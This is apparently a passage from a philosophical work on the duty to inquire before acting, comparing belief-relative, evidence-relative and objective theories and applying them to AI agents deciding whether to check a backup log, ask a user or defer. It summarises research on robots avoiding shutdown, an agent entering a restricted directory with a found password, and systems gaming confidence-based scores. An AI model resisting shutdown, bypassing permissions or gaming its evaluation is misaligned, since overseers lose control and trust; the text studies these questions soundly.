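The simplest remedy would be to add a duty to inquire. Smith thinks every version of this fails. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) gives two examples: a duty to question all one's beliefs, which is bad advice, and a duty to reflect to some reasonable degree, which is too vague to help. Lee-Stronach quotes Smith's further complaint that some of these duties have no rationale.

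Ross is more definite. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, he says that a man should act only when his time is about to run out or when he thinks that further consideration would not improve his judgement. This is too demanding, because it would make a doctor with a free afternoon spend all of it choosing between two harmless creams if she thought she might learn something. But his rationale is that the agent should have in mind, as an ideal, the effort that would *in fact* produce the right result, and that careful thought is likely to bring him nearer to it. So Ross explains inquiry by something that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, although he thinks that duty itself does. Smith's main example tests whether a belief-relative theory can explain inquiry without relying on anything belief-independent.

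### Claire's Choice

Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay off either Max or Mina. Her moral code requires her to lay off the employee she believes is less productive. If she has no belief about that, the second-best option is to lay off the one she believes was hired more recently, and she knows that this is Max. She also knows that one of them is less productive, but not which. If she investigates, she will find out. She correctly believes all this, and she will carry out whichever duty she ends up with.

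It seems clear that Claire ought to investigate. The belief-relative principle that Smith considers gives her a derived duty to do so if and only if she believes that investigating would lead her to produce the most deontic value, or weight of duty, afterwards. For example, if laying off the less productive employee after an inquiry has a value of 2, and laying off Max without one has a value of 1, she ought to inquire. Smith argues that nobody who holds a belief-relative theory is entitled to assign values like these.

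On an objective theory, Claire ought to lay off the less productive employee whether or not she investigates, so investigating helps her do what she already ought to do. On the belief-relative theory, she has no such duty yet. If she doesn't investigate, her duty is to lay off Max, and she fulfils it completely by doing so. If she does investigate, she creates a duty to lay off whoever turns out to be less productive. This new duty is weightier, in that violating it would be worse. Smith asks why anyone should give herself a weightier duty just to fulfil it.

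### Devon's Promise

Smith thinks that we have no reason to take on a weightier duty rather than a lighter one, and she supports this with a case about promises. Kate asks Devon to look after her cat next week, and Fred asks him to look after his goldfish. Kate and Fred could each find someone equally good, but if Devon promises to look after an animal, it will eat only if he feeds it. Breaking the promise about the cat would be worse, so that promise would create the weightier duty. Yet Devon has no reason to prefer making that promise, and he may promise to feed the goldfish instead.

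Smith (1997), in *A Paradox of Promising*, had already given an explanation. Breaking a promise has negative value, but keeping one adds no value to the act. She argues for this with the example of a dean who has money for one temporary teaching post. If the classics department gets the money, it will hire the dean's cousin. Other departments need the post more, so giving the money to classics is worth 2 and giving it elsewhere is worth 8. The dean could promise the money to classics first. Suppose breaking this promise is worth −10. The table shows what each course of action is worth if keeping the promise adds 10 and if it adds nothing.

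| What the dean does | Keeping a promise earns 10 | Keeping a promise earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises, then gives the money to classics | 12 | 2 |
| Promises, then gives it elsewhere | −2 | −2 |
| Doesn't promise, gives it to classics | 2 | 2 |
| Doesn't promise, gives it elsewhere | 8 | 8 |

If keeping promises has positive value, morality *requires* the dean to promise the money to classics and so get her cousin a job. If it has none, she ought to make no promise and give the money to a department that needs it more.

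Smith applies the same rule to Claire. She would herself create both the duty to lay off Max and the duty to lay off the less productive employee, so fulfilling either is worth 0. Investigating therefore gains nothing, and Claire ought not to do it if it takes any trouble. The objective view gave a very similar result for Jill's blood test, but here the cause is that duty depends on Claire's beliefs.

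A belief-relative theorist can't reply, as an objectivist can, that Claire's investigation would *discover* a duty instead of creating one. On his theory, Claire has no duty to lay off Mina until she believes that Mina is the less productive. Kiesewetter's dynamic view allows a duty about tomorrow to depend on what Claire would learn today, but only on what she would learn if she inquired *as she ought to*. It therefore presupposes the duty to investigate, which Smith says these theories can't explain.

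### Swenson's ideals

Swenson accepts what Smith says about Devon but denies that Claire's case is similar. He starts with two business owners. One pays her employees what she believes to be a living wage. The other can't afford to, so she pays them as close to a living wage as she can. Both act as they ought, but what the second owner does is regrettable in some way. Swenson concludes that some duties include an ideal, which is what the duty would require if nothing prevented it, and a further principle about how to come closest to the ideal when it can't be met. Other things being equal, an act that comes closer to the ideal has more deontic value.

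For layoffs, the ideal is to lay off the employee one believes to be the least productive. Laying off the most recent hire only approximates this. So Claire achieves the ideal if she investigates and falls short of it if she doesn't, which is why Swenson thinks that 2 and 1 are reasonable values. But for promises, the ideal is to keep all the promises one has made. Devon can do that by feeding the goldfish, feeding the cat or making no promise at all, so choosing the goldfish is not regrettable.

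Swenson's argument doesn't depend on the positive numbers. He notes that an act that achieves the ideal could be worth 0, and one that falls short less than 0, even though both fulfil duties that the agent has created. Claire would still do better by investigating, and Swenson wouldn't have to say that fulfilling a created duty has positive value.

Swenson's other example involves two ideals. Daisy has promised to give a lecture, and her daughter is seriously ill. If Daisy researches clinics, she will find the best one, far away, and will have to break her promise to take her daughter there. If she doesn't, she may use the local clinic and keep her promise. It seems she ought to do the research, and Swenson accounts for this by adding that the ideal of caring for one's child matters more here than the ideal of keeping promises. He admits that more complicated cases would need more principles,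 but he is confident that suitable ones will always exist. He reasons that if someone has a duty to inquire, failing to inquire will be regrettable, and this shows that she has not achieved some ideal.

That confidence weakens the reply as an explanation. If we choose the ideals so that they yield the duties we already believe in, they can't explain why we have those duties. Swenson partly concedes this, saying that the ideals may only reveal the deontic values, not explain them, and that he would be satisfied with this result.

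Swenson's ideal for layoffs also seems to be the wrong one. Suppose a hypnotist offers to pick an employee at random and make Claire firmly believe that this employee is the less productive one. Claire would then lay off the employee she believed to be less productive, so she would achieve Swenson's ideal as fully as if she had investigated. If hypnosis were quicker than investigating, it would be the better choice by that ideal.

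Swenson could require the belief to rest on evidence. This rules out the hypnotist, but it doesn't explain why a good inquiry is better than a poor one. Suppose one inquiry would leave Claire 60 per cent confident about who was less productive and another 99 per cent. She would act on her evidence in both cases. The more thorough inquiry is better because it makes her more likely to lay off the employee who *is* less productive, and the ideal must include this to explain her duty.

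### Lee-Stronach's reply

Another of Lee-Stronach's objections to Swenson's account is that coming closer to an ideal isn't always better. Suppose that Claire could learn who was less productive only by invading the employees' privacy. Investigating would bring her closer to the ideal, but acting on merit may be valuable only if she has respected the people she is judging.

Lee-Stronach also objects to using regret to measure deontic value. In his example, a manager must lay off Max, Mina or Manuel. Productivity favours laying off Manuel, the number of dependants favours laying off Mina, and fairness favours laying off Max, so any choice will be regrettable in some respect. He infers that if regret measures deontic value, every option is worth less than some other option, and so the options have no consistent value. This goes too far, because an act can be regrettable in one respect without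 being more regrettable overall, and Swenson allows some ideals to matter more than others.

Lee-Stronach's most damaging point is that Swenson's account doesn't apply to uncertain inquiries. If an investigation has a 99 per cent chance of giving the right answer, the ideals don't determine whether Claire should undertake it.

Lee-Stronach's own proposal is the value-of-information calculation for layoffs described earlier, which replaces beliefs with degrees of belief. Smith limits her argument to people who have false beliefs or no beliefs about the relevant facts. Lee-Stronach replies that someone can have no belief about which employee is less productive and still be about equally confident in each possibility. Claire's evidence may not support an exact probability, so he lets the probability that Max is the less productive lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If a just layoff is worth 0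 and an unjust one about −1, laying off either employee now has an expected value between −0.4 and −0.6. The 99 per cent inquiry has a higher expected value for every probability in the range, so Claire ought to investigate.

This calculation works even if fulfilling a duty has zero value. It also answers a question Smith put to anyone taking this approach. If laying off someone who is certainly the least productive has a given deontic value, she asked, what is the value of laying off someone who has a 0.9 or 0.4 chance of being the least productive? On Lee-Stronach's scale the values are −0.1 and −0.6, and they don't require a separate duty for each degree of confidence.

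The three accounts value Claire's options like this:

| What Claire does | Smith | Swenson | Lee-Stronach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates, then lays off the employee she finds less productive | 0 | 2 | about −0.01 |
| Lays off Max without investigating | 0 | 1 | about −0.5 |

Lee-Stronach presents the change as one from beliefs to degrees of belief, but he also makes the injustice of laying off Max independent of Claire's probabilities, which matters more. On the code that Smith describes, Claire fulfils her duty completely if she lays off Max in ignorance, and this is worth 0 even if Mina is in fact less productive. On Lee-Stronach's scale the same act is worth about −1, because it is unjust to Max whether or not Claire could have known. What Claire *ought* to do still depends on her probabilities.

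Smith could fairly say that this is no longer the theory she was attacking. A deontologist who likes belief-relative duties need not mind, since he can still say that Claire did nothing wrong if she investigated carefully and got an unlucky result. Smith's own theory has a similar structure. *Making Morality Work* defends a two-level account in which people try to follow an objective theory indirectly, using simpler guides they can apply with the information they have.

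### Why a common scale matters

Smith's belief-relative code goes wrong at one step of the proof that free evidence never lowers expected value. That step requires an act's value now to equal the average of the values it might have after the inquiry. Lee-Stronach's scale meets this requirement. If Claire thinks the two employees equally likely to be the less productive, laying off Max is worth about −0.5 now. After an inquiry that is 99 per cent reliable, it will be worth about −0.01 or −0.99, with equal probability, so the average is still −0.5.

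Smith's code fails this condition. Laying off Max has a value of 0 now, because it fulfils the duty that Claire has in her ignorance. If she investigates and finds that Max is less productive, its value will still be 0. If she finds that Mina is less productive, laying off Max will violate a duty and have a negative value, say −2. The average is −1, so the prospect of an inquiry has made laying off Max look worse, though nothing about Max or Mina has changed. The *best* act has a value of 0 both before and after the inquiry, whatever she finds, so information can never have any value on such a scale.

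Swenson's values make investigating better, by 1. But they pass the test only if laying off Max would be worth exactly 0 after Claire learned that Mina was the less productive one, and his account doesn't guarantee this. If violating a duty has negative value, as Smith holds, they fail the test. His account doesn't determine the gain of 1 either, so Claire can't use his values to decide how much trouble the investigation is worth.

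Prospective consequentialism easily passes the test. As Zimmerman describes Moore's theory, a person's duty depends on how valuable each of her options is. Prospectivists keep that value and change only how duty depends on it. A complete cure is worth 50 and John's death is worth −100 whether or not Jill has tested his blood. Before a perfect blood test, giving him B is worth −25 on average. Afterwards it will be worth either 50 or −100, which still averages −25.

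On this theory, Jill gets no credit for fulfilling a duty as such, so Smith's point about Devon is no objection to it. The 90 per cent test is an example. Before the test, giving C is 65 worse in expected value than giving A, the best drug. If the test points to B, giving C becomes 125 worse than giving A, so Jill's duty not to give C becomes much weightier. She would fulfil this duty, but she would give John A with or without the test, so his prospects are worth 40 either way and she has no duty to order it. The perfect test also creates weightier duties, but she ought to order it because it raises the value of John's prospects from 40 to 50.

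The same holds when Jill is unsure about values, for example when a cure requires her to kill a dog or wipe out a species of lichen. Asking a moral adviser may change her estimate of what each cure is worth, but not how much the dog or the lichen matters, so she is estimating the same thing before and after she asks.

Even with a common scale, a theory that uses the agent's actual beliefs may not require checking. If office gossip had made Claire certain that Mina was less productive, an investigation would be worth nothing by her own probabilities, just as moral inquiry was for the father who had no doubts about the vaccines. But the probabilities her evidence supports would still give her a reason to investigate.

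Absolute duties are harder to put on a common scale. An absolutist may think that a good enough result can justify a small risk of violating such a duty, but that nothing can justify a large one. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, explains that it is hard to find numbers to match this view because, if some amount of good outweighs a small risk, a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk. Barrington argues that none of the four leading models of absolutist choice meets all the requirements for a satisfactory one, and proposes a new model that gives outcomes a "duty value" and filters out certain acts. A judge who holds that she must never convict an innocent person needs some model of this kind to decide how long to delay a trial for another forensic test, or when the remaining doubt is small enough to proceed. Lee-Stronach replies to worries like this that decision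 theorists have already extended their methods to values that always take priority over others. He thinks that critics would have to show that no such extension can work for duties.

Dependence on evidence can't explain the duty to check by itself. If all that mattered was that Jill acted as her evidence supported, she could do that with hardly any evidence. She has a reason to get more because John's recovery is worth the same whatever she knows, and better evidence gives him a better chance of it. Objectivists agree about what his recovery is worth, but they rank her options by what would actually happen, so when she can treat him at once they have to prefer a lucky guess to the test. A perspectivist who isn't a consequentialist can explain the duty as a prospective consequentialist does, if he counts some things as bad whatever the agent knows. In Claire's case, he has to accept that laying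 off the wrong person is an injustice even if she had no way to find out that it was the wrong person.

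## What each view implies for an AI system that can check before acting

An AI agent can face a choice much like Jill's. Such an agent is a program, usually running on a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages and changing files. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and it finds a large folder that nobody has opened for a year. Deleting the folder gains 5 if a backup exists and loses 1,000 if none does. On the agent's evidence, there is a 2 per cent chance that no backup exists. The agent can find out for certain by reading the backup log, which takes time and computing worth 1.

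| What the agent does | Backup exists (98%) | No backup (2%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes at once | 5 | −1,000 | −15.1 |
| Reads the log, then deletes only if there is a backup | 4 | −1 | 3.9 |
| Leaves the folder alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the prospective view, the agent ought to read the log. If *p* is the chance that there is no backup, reading the log first has an expected value of 5(1 − *p*) − 1, and deleting at once has an expected value of 5(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*. Checking is therefore better than deleting whenever *p* is above 0.1 per cent. Above 80 per cent, the agent should leave the folder alone without looking, because it would probably find no backup and have checked for nothing.

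If 98 of 100 folders like this one have a backup, the objective view implies that the agent ought to delete those 98 at once, for a value of 5 instead of the 4 it would get by reading the log first. It ought to leave the other two alone, for 0 instead of −1. On this view, reading the log is therefore wrong in all 100 cases, including the two where it saves the files.

### How to score a system

Developers train and test AI systems by scoring what they do, so they have to choose a standard. The most literal version of the objective view would count how often a system did the act that was in fact best. Here are three systems on the same 100 folders:

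| System | Times it did the best act | Total outcome | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes at once | 98 | −1,510 | 2,000 |
| Always reads the log first | 0 | 390 | 100 |
| Never deletes | 2 | 0 | 490 |

Scoring systems by how often they perform the best act ranks the worst system first and gives the best system zero. To maximise this score, a system should delete a folder at once whenever a backup is more likely than not to exist. When the chance that there is no backup is 49 per cent, that policy loses about 487 per folder on average.

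Less literal counts have a milder form of the same fault. If the developer counts the folders each system cleared without losing any files, the first two systems tie at 98, and the one that gambles ranks higher if speed matters at all.

Adam Kalai and colleagues similarly complain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model does best by always guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *t* is 99.9 per cent, a wrong answer loses 999 points. The folder case has the same structure, since deleting at once is 1 better than checking first if there is a backup, and 999 worse if there isn't.

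Adding up outcomes gives the right ranking. Adding up shortfalls does too, because the two methods always give the same ranking when the choice doesn't affect the facts, as in Jill's case. Both scores use only what actually happened, not the system's probabilities or anyone else's, yet they reward the conduct that prospectivists recommend.

To see why, let *o* be everything the system observes before it chooses, and let π(*o*) be the act it then does. Over many cases, its average outcome is

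Σₒ *P*(*o*) · Σₛ *P*(*s* | *o*) · *V*(π(*o*), *s*)

where *s* is the state of the world and *V* the value of the act in that state. The inner sum is the expected value of the act given what the system has observed. The system can choose separately for each observation, so it gets the highest average by always doing the act with the highest expected value on its evidence. If one of the acts is to observe something more, the same reasoning applies to the whole plan.

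An objectivist can welcome this result. A developer chooses among systems, and the system that checks will actually do best, so the developer ought to build that one. This reply is stronger here than in the earlier case of a nurse who ought to form a habit of looking up allergies, because one system may handle a million folders. If the losses are independent, a system that always deletes at once will almost certainly lose between 14.5 and 15.7 million, so it hardly matters whether the developer considers actual or expected results. But the objectivist still has to say that the developer ought to build a system that does the wrong thing with every folder, while a prospectivist can approve of both the system and its acts.

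The result assumes that the system chooses using only what it can observe. A policy of deleting exactly the folders that have a backup, without reading the log, would average 4.9, compared with 3.9 for checking, but no system can follow it because the folders look alike until it reads the log. Practice cases sometimes make the folders distinguishable by accident. If all the practice folders without backups have odd names, training will teach the system to go by the name instead of checking, and it will then delete real folders that have no backup.

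The scores also have to include rare disasters. If a developer scores a system on 50 folders, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them have backups. In that case deleting at once averages 5 and checking averages 4, so the scores favour deleting without checking. If only one folder in 500 lacks a backup, checking is still worth more than deleting at once, by 3.99 to 2.99. But there is a 37 per cent chance that a set of 500 practice folders will all have backups. Developers can add extra folders without backups, but they then have to reweight the results, or the system will learn to check when the real risk is too small to justify it.

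### When the system's own probabilities are wrong

Scoring by outcomes also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on what the system believes. Suppose an AI system takes Jill's place and is 99 per cent sure, for no good reason, that drug B is the cure. By its own probabilities, giving B is worth 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 100 = 48.5 and the blood test is worth 46, so it skips the test. It will do so whenever its confidence in either drug is above about 97.3 per cent.

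As with the doctor who misread the literature, this is acceptable on a belief-relative view of duty but not on an evidence-relative view, because the evidence is evenly balanced.

In the folder case, a small mistake about the risk is enough to make the agent skip the check. If it puts the risk at 0.05 per cent when its evidence supports 2 per cent, it will value deleting at once at about 4.5 and reading the log at about 4.0. It will then delete, which loses 19 in expected value compared with checking. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because reading the log needlessly never reduces the value by more than 1. So an agent with any reason to doubt its own estimates has a reason to check, and that reason is strong when the estimate is just below the threshold.

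That doubt can rest on good evidence. A system is *calibrated* if, for example, the things it rates 99 per cent likely happen 99 per cent of the time. Suppose its records show that one in a hundred of the folders it rated 99.95 per cent safe had no backup. Its evidence then supports a risk of about 1 per cent, even if its own estimate is lower, and it ought to read the log. Few doctors have such a record, but developers can compile one for an AI system from thousands of test cases and give it to the system.

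A defender of the belief-relative view may reply that the system can act only on the probabilities it has. This is true, so telling a badly calibrated system to follow its evidence won't help much. But it is a poor reason to score the system by its own confidence. If a developer graded each act by whether it was best given the system's stated probabilities, the system could get full marks by always stating certainty, since an agent that is certain never has a reason to check. Scoring by outcomes penalises the overconfident system in Jill's place, which averages −25, while a system that tests averages 46.

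### Asking a person

An agent can also check by asking someone. It might ask the folder's owner whether there is a backup, which is a question about facts, or whether she wants the folder deleted, which is a question about her wishes. Either answer is evidence, but asking interrupts her.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an early formal treatment of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an act but doesn't know its value to a human, *U*, which may be negative. The robot can act, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows *U* and lets the robot act only if *U* is positive. The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot can do alone, is

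Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. This is the earlier formula for the value of information, with the human's decision as the result of the inquiry, so it is never negative. If the folder's owner knows whether there is a backup and answering takes her no trouble, then asking her is worth 0.98 × 5 − 0, or 4.9. It is worth nothing to an agent that is certain there is a backup. The robot therefore defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants, and the more mistakes it expects the human to make, the less it gains by deferring.

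Later work has mostly examined how easily this result fails. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that if people sometimes give orders that don't match their own preferences, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that just obeys. It can also serve them worse if it is wrong about what they care about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) constructed cases in which a programmer's mistake about the possible values removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. An overconfident system in Jill's place would also lack that reason, because a system that wrongly rules out being mistaken expects to learn nothing from being stopped.

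*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) applies Neth's work on declining free information, discussed earlier, to the off-switch game. An AI system might not value learning, for example because it follows a theory of rational choice other than expected value. Or it might value learning but doubt that the human's response would reveal what she really prefers. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues drop another assumption, that the human knows everything the robot knows. They find that even a robot that wants only what a perfectly rational human wants will sometimes avoid being switched off. For instance, an agent that has already read the log may serve the owner better by deleting the folder than by asking her, if she wrongly thinks there is no backup and would stop it.

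People also answer carelessly. If there is a probability *f* that the owner clicks "yes" without looking, asking her is worth 3.9 − 20*f*. At 10 per cent this is 1.9. Above 19.5 per cent, the agent should leave the folder alone. If she always clicks "yes", asking is worth −16.1, which is worse than deleting at once because the agent has also wasted her time. The value of *f* depends partly on how often the agent asks. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) warned that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them used to confirming everything. So an agent deciding whether to ask also has to count how the question will affect the usefulness of later answers.

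Asking an owner can give an agent permission as well as information, whereas reading a log gives only information. The off-switch game leaves out this difference. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the owner wants her folder deleted, an unwanted deletion would lose 100 units of value, and asking would lose 1. If her answer matters only as information, it is worth 0.1, so the agent ought not to ask. But the folder is hers, so her "yes" would also give permission. Similarly, a doctor who correctly predicts that John would agree to an operation still has to ask him. Prospective consequentialists can include this in the calculation by giving value to people making their own decisions, but they then have to say how much value.

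### What a system that can search already knows

Many AI agents can search a company's files, the web and years of correspondence in seconds. If available evidence counts as an agent's own, such an agent already has almost all the evidence there is, including the backup log. It then has no more reason to read the log than Jill had to open the report in her tray.

It seems better to count as evidence only what the agent has taken in, and to treat each search as an act that takes time and effort. For a language model, this evidence is the text it is currently working on and whatever it can recall from its training. Recall can take effort too. A model may have learned in training that drives of this type have no automatic backup, but recall it only if it reasons about the folder for a few more steps. Those steps are a form of checking that takes little effort.

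The duty to check extends much further when searches take little effort. The threshold for reading the log is the value lost by reading it divided by 1,000, so if that loss is 0.01 instead of 1, the agent ought to read the log whenever the risk is above 0.001 per cent. The agent could then seldom defend a bad deletion by saying that it didn't know. But it could also search the wiki, the calendar, old emails and the websites of the backup software's suppliers. Perfect information about the backup is worth 4.9, so the total loss from searching ought to be less than that, a limit the agent would reach after 490 searches at 0.01 each. It should stop well before then, because most of those searches have almost no chance of changing what it does.

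Kiesewetter's dynamic view gives a sensible standard for what the agent ought to do later. The standard takes the log into account, because the agent ought to read it. If a former employee's private mailbox contains a note about the folder, but nothing suggests looking there, the standard leaves that note out.

A search can itself cause harm. In one example in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit and gives her income and social security number. The model finds a page offering instant verification if it puts both in a web address. Opening that address would answer her question but also send her number to strangers. OpenAI's preferred response is to keep looking and work out from her income that she probably qualifies. A prospectivist would explain this by subtracting the harm from the value of the inquiry, as with John's distress at a test result.

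### The companies' written guidance

Developers have published instructions that bear on when a model should ask, check or proceed. None was written to take a side in the dispute between objectivists and prospectivists, but several passages come close to one of the views.

The 2025 Model Spec is the most explicit about probabilities. In it, OpenAI told models acting as agents to minimise "expected irreversible costs" from a misunderstanding when a user's goals or values are unclear. This is prospectivist language, because an expected cost depends on how likely a loss is, not on whether it occurs. The rule is too cautious by itself. Leaving the folder alone has no irreversible costs, so an agent that followed only this rule would never delete anything. The rule has to be combined with the user's request and OpenAI's advice against asking trivial questions.

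In the same document, OpenAI imagined a user who asks a model to unsubscribe her from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI says a good response would offer to show her the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Archiving corresponds to drug A. Suppose our agent could move the folder to a holding area, which would be worth 4 whether or not there was a backup. Reading the log would then add only 0.98, because the agent would have a decent option in any case. That is less than the 1 lost by reading it, so the agent ought to move the folder without reading the log.

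Other passages in the 2025 version fit expected value less well. If a model remains unsure how its user would trade cost against speed or quality, it should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios, and avoid significant risks that nobody has approved. This is closer to the minimax rule that Smith suggests for Harry, who can't tell how likely the harms are. A model must also stay within the scope it has agreed with the user whatever its evidence favours, even when going beyond that scope seems to be in her best interest.

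OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. The word "foreseeable" makes this standard evidence-relative. It excludes consequences that no one could have predicted, which an objectivist would count. It also covers consequences that an overconfident model could have foreseen but didn't, which a belief-relative view would leave out.

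Under the new version, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes it, a model facing something unclear, sensitive or expensive should state its assumption or ask, instead of silently deciding. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed. The prospective view easily explains why. Suppose a payment to a fraudster would lose 2,000 and asking costs 1. The agent ought to ask whenever the chance of fraud is above one in 2,000. The chance is well below that for a familiar bill to a familiar account, but may be far above it for a bill with new bank details, even though most people who change banks are honest. On the objective view, the agent ought to pay without asking whenever the new details are genuine.

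Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compares the two versions closely in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The bank-details example seems open to this criticism. Fraud is a well-known danger and asking takes little effort, so nearly any theory on which evidence matters would recommend asking. In a harder example, the chance of fraud would be near the threshold, or the user would be asleep while a late fee built up.

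According to Mowshowitz, a model should also check when it expects that the user might not endorse her request on reflection, such as a request to send an angry email. It can raise the point with her, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. This rule applies however good the prediction is, so the reason for checking is not only the value of information. Her answer also has authority, which the off-switch game leaves out.

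A stricter rule in the new version requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation. The rule overrides the model's own probabilities, and the folder example illustrates why that might be wise. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, where deleting the folder is worth 5 whether or not there is a backup. By its own reckoning, deleting at once is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 15.1, or about 4.8, while reading the log is still worth 3.9, so it will delete the folder. If the folder turns out to be real, one mistaken belief has led the agent to take a gamble worth −15.1. A prospectivist who thought such judgements were often wrong could support the rule as the policy with the best prospects, though one who trusted the agent's judgement would have no use for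 it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has meanwhile moved its general section on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can.

OpenAI doesn't ask its models to be consequentialists. The company's *our approach to the model spec*, which explains an earlier version of the spec, says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and not one that models should pursue autonomously. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, within human intent and oversight. Models should therefore weigh risks mostly on behalf of the person they are working for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec.

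Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Its advice about long tasks is nonetheless close to a value-of-information calculation, and it matches the prospective account of checking except that it gives no numbers. Waiting for a human can take a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as making its choices clear and reversible and continuing with other work. But a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

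Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or *would prohibit if asked*. Read literally, this second condition resembles the objective view, since whether someone would say no is a fact Claude may have no way of knowing. If they would have said yes, the condition gives Claude no reason to ask. In practice Claude can only estimate what they would say, and the estimate is worth improving when the stakes are high. The duty to ask therefore has to come from the passage about destructive actions.

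The Model Spec has a rule for simulations. Anthropic's constitution instead tells Claude to be especially careful about concluding that a situation is unreal, to consider what would be at stake if it were real, and to err on the side of caution. Claude still estimates the probabilities itself, but is warned that it will probably err toward judging a situation unreal. OpenAI's rule is easier to test and harder for a model to reason its way around, but Anthropic's approach may work better in cases that no rule anticipates.

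Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which Constantin mentions as a rival to OpenAI's, appeared in September 2026. According to a report in THE Journal that month, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft puts human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

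Microsoft's rule resembles an absolute duty more than any of the three views. Suppose the backup log is in a directory that the agent has no permission to open, though it could get in with a password it has come across. Reading the log that way and then deleting the folder would be worth 3.9 on the original figures. Under the rule, the agent has to leave the folder alone, which is worth 0, and report that it couldn't finish. A prospectivist might object to giving up 3.9, but the figures leave out the effects of agents making a habit of using passwords they find. They also come from the agent's own estimate of when breaking a rule is worthwhile, which its developers have good reason not to rely on.

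## Whether today's AI agents check before acting

Developers can tell a model to check before it acts, but only tests and incidents show whether it does. Researchers usually measure this by removing a detail from a task and giving the agent a way to ask for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models on office tasks with missing details. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they did so on average nearly halfway through the task, when an agent may already have acted on a wrong guess.

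Asking often isn't necessarily good, since some questions are needless. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, used another language model to grade the questions, and it judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. Prompting alone doesn't seem to fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that it made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

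### Questions that would change the plan

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compute whether a question was worth asking instead of relying on a grader's opinion, which is a weak standard. In their 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, the agent gets a request and some incomplete records. Before it submits a plan, it can question a simulated operator who knows the missing facts. The operator is a program that imitates how people replied in an earlier experiment. The researchers warn the agent that only its first plan counts.

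In one task, two vehicles collect passengers. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, neither of which is in the records. Vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan and vehicle 2's doesn't. To identify such facts, let ℓ₀(*x*) be the loss from plan *x* if the records are right and ℓ₁(*x*) its loss if the hidden fact holds, where 0 means that the plan is the best possible and 1 that nobody can carry it out. The regret from not knowing the fact is

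Δ = minₓ max(ℓ₀(*x*), ℓ₁(*x*))

which is the loss that the safest plan can still incur. If Δ is zero, one plan is best either way, so learning which possibility holds has no value. If Δ is positive, no single plan is best both ways, and the information has some value for any agent that gives each possibility some chance. Because the formula contains no probabilities, it can't show how much the information is worth on the agent's evidence.

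The researchers paired facts that matter with look-alikes that have zero regret, as a measure of needless asking. They tested four models:

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Relevant facts learned | Look-alike facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
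| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5 to 28 per cent of their plans failed in this way, so most failures came from not finding out the facts. The models that did ask questions showed only a slight preference for the facts that mattered. On the 17 large tasks for which the researchers could prove which plan was best, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the look-alikes.

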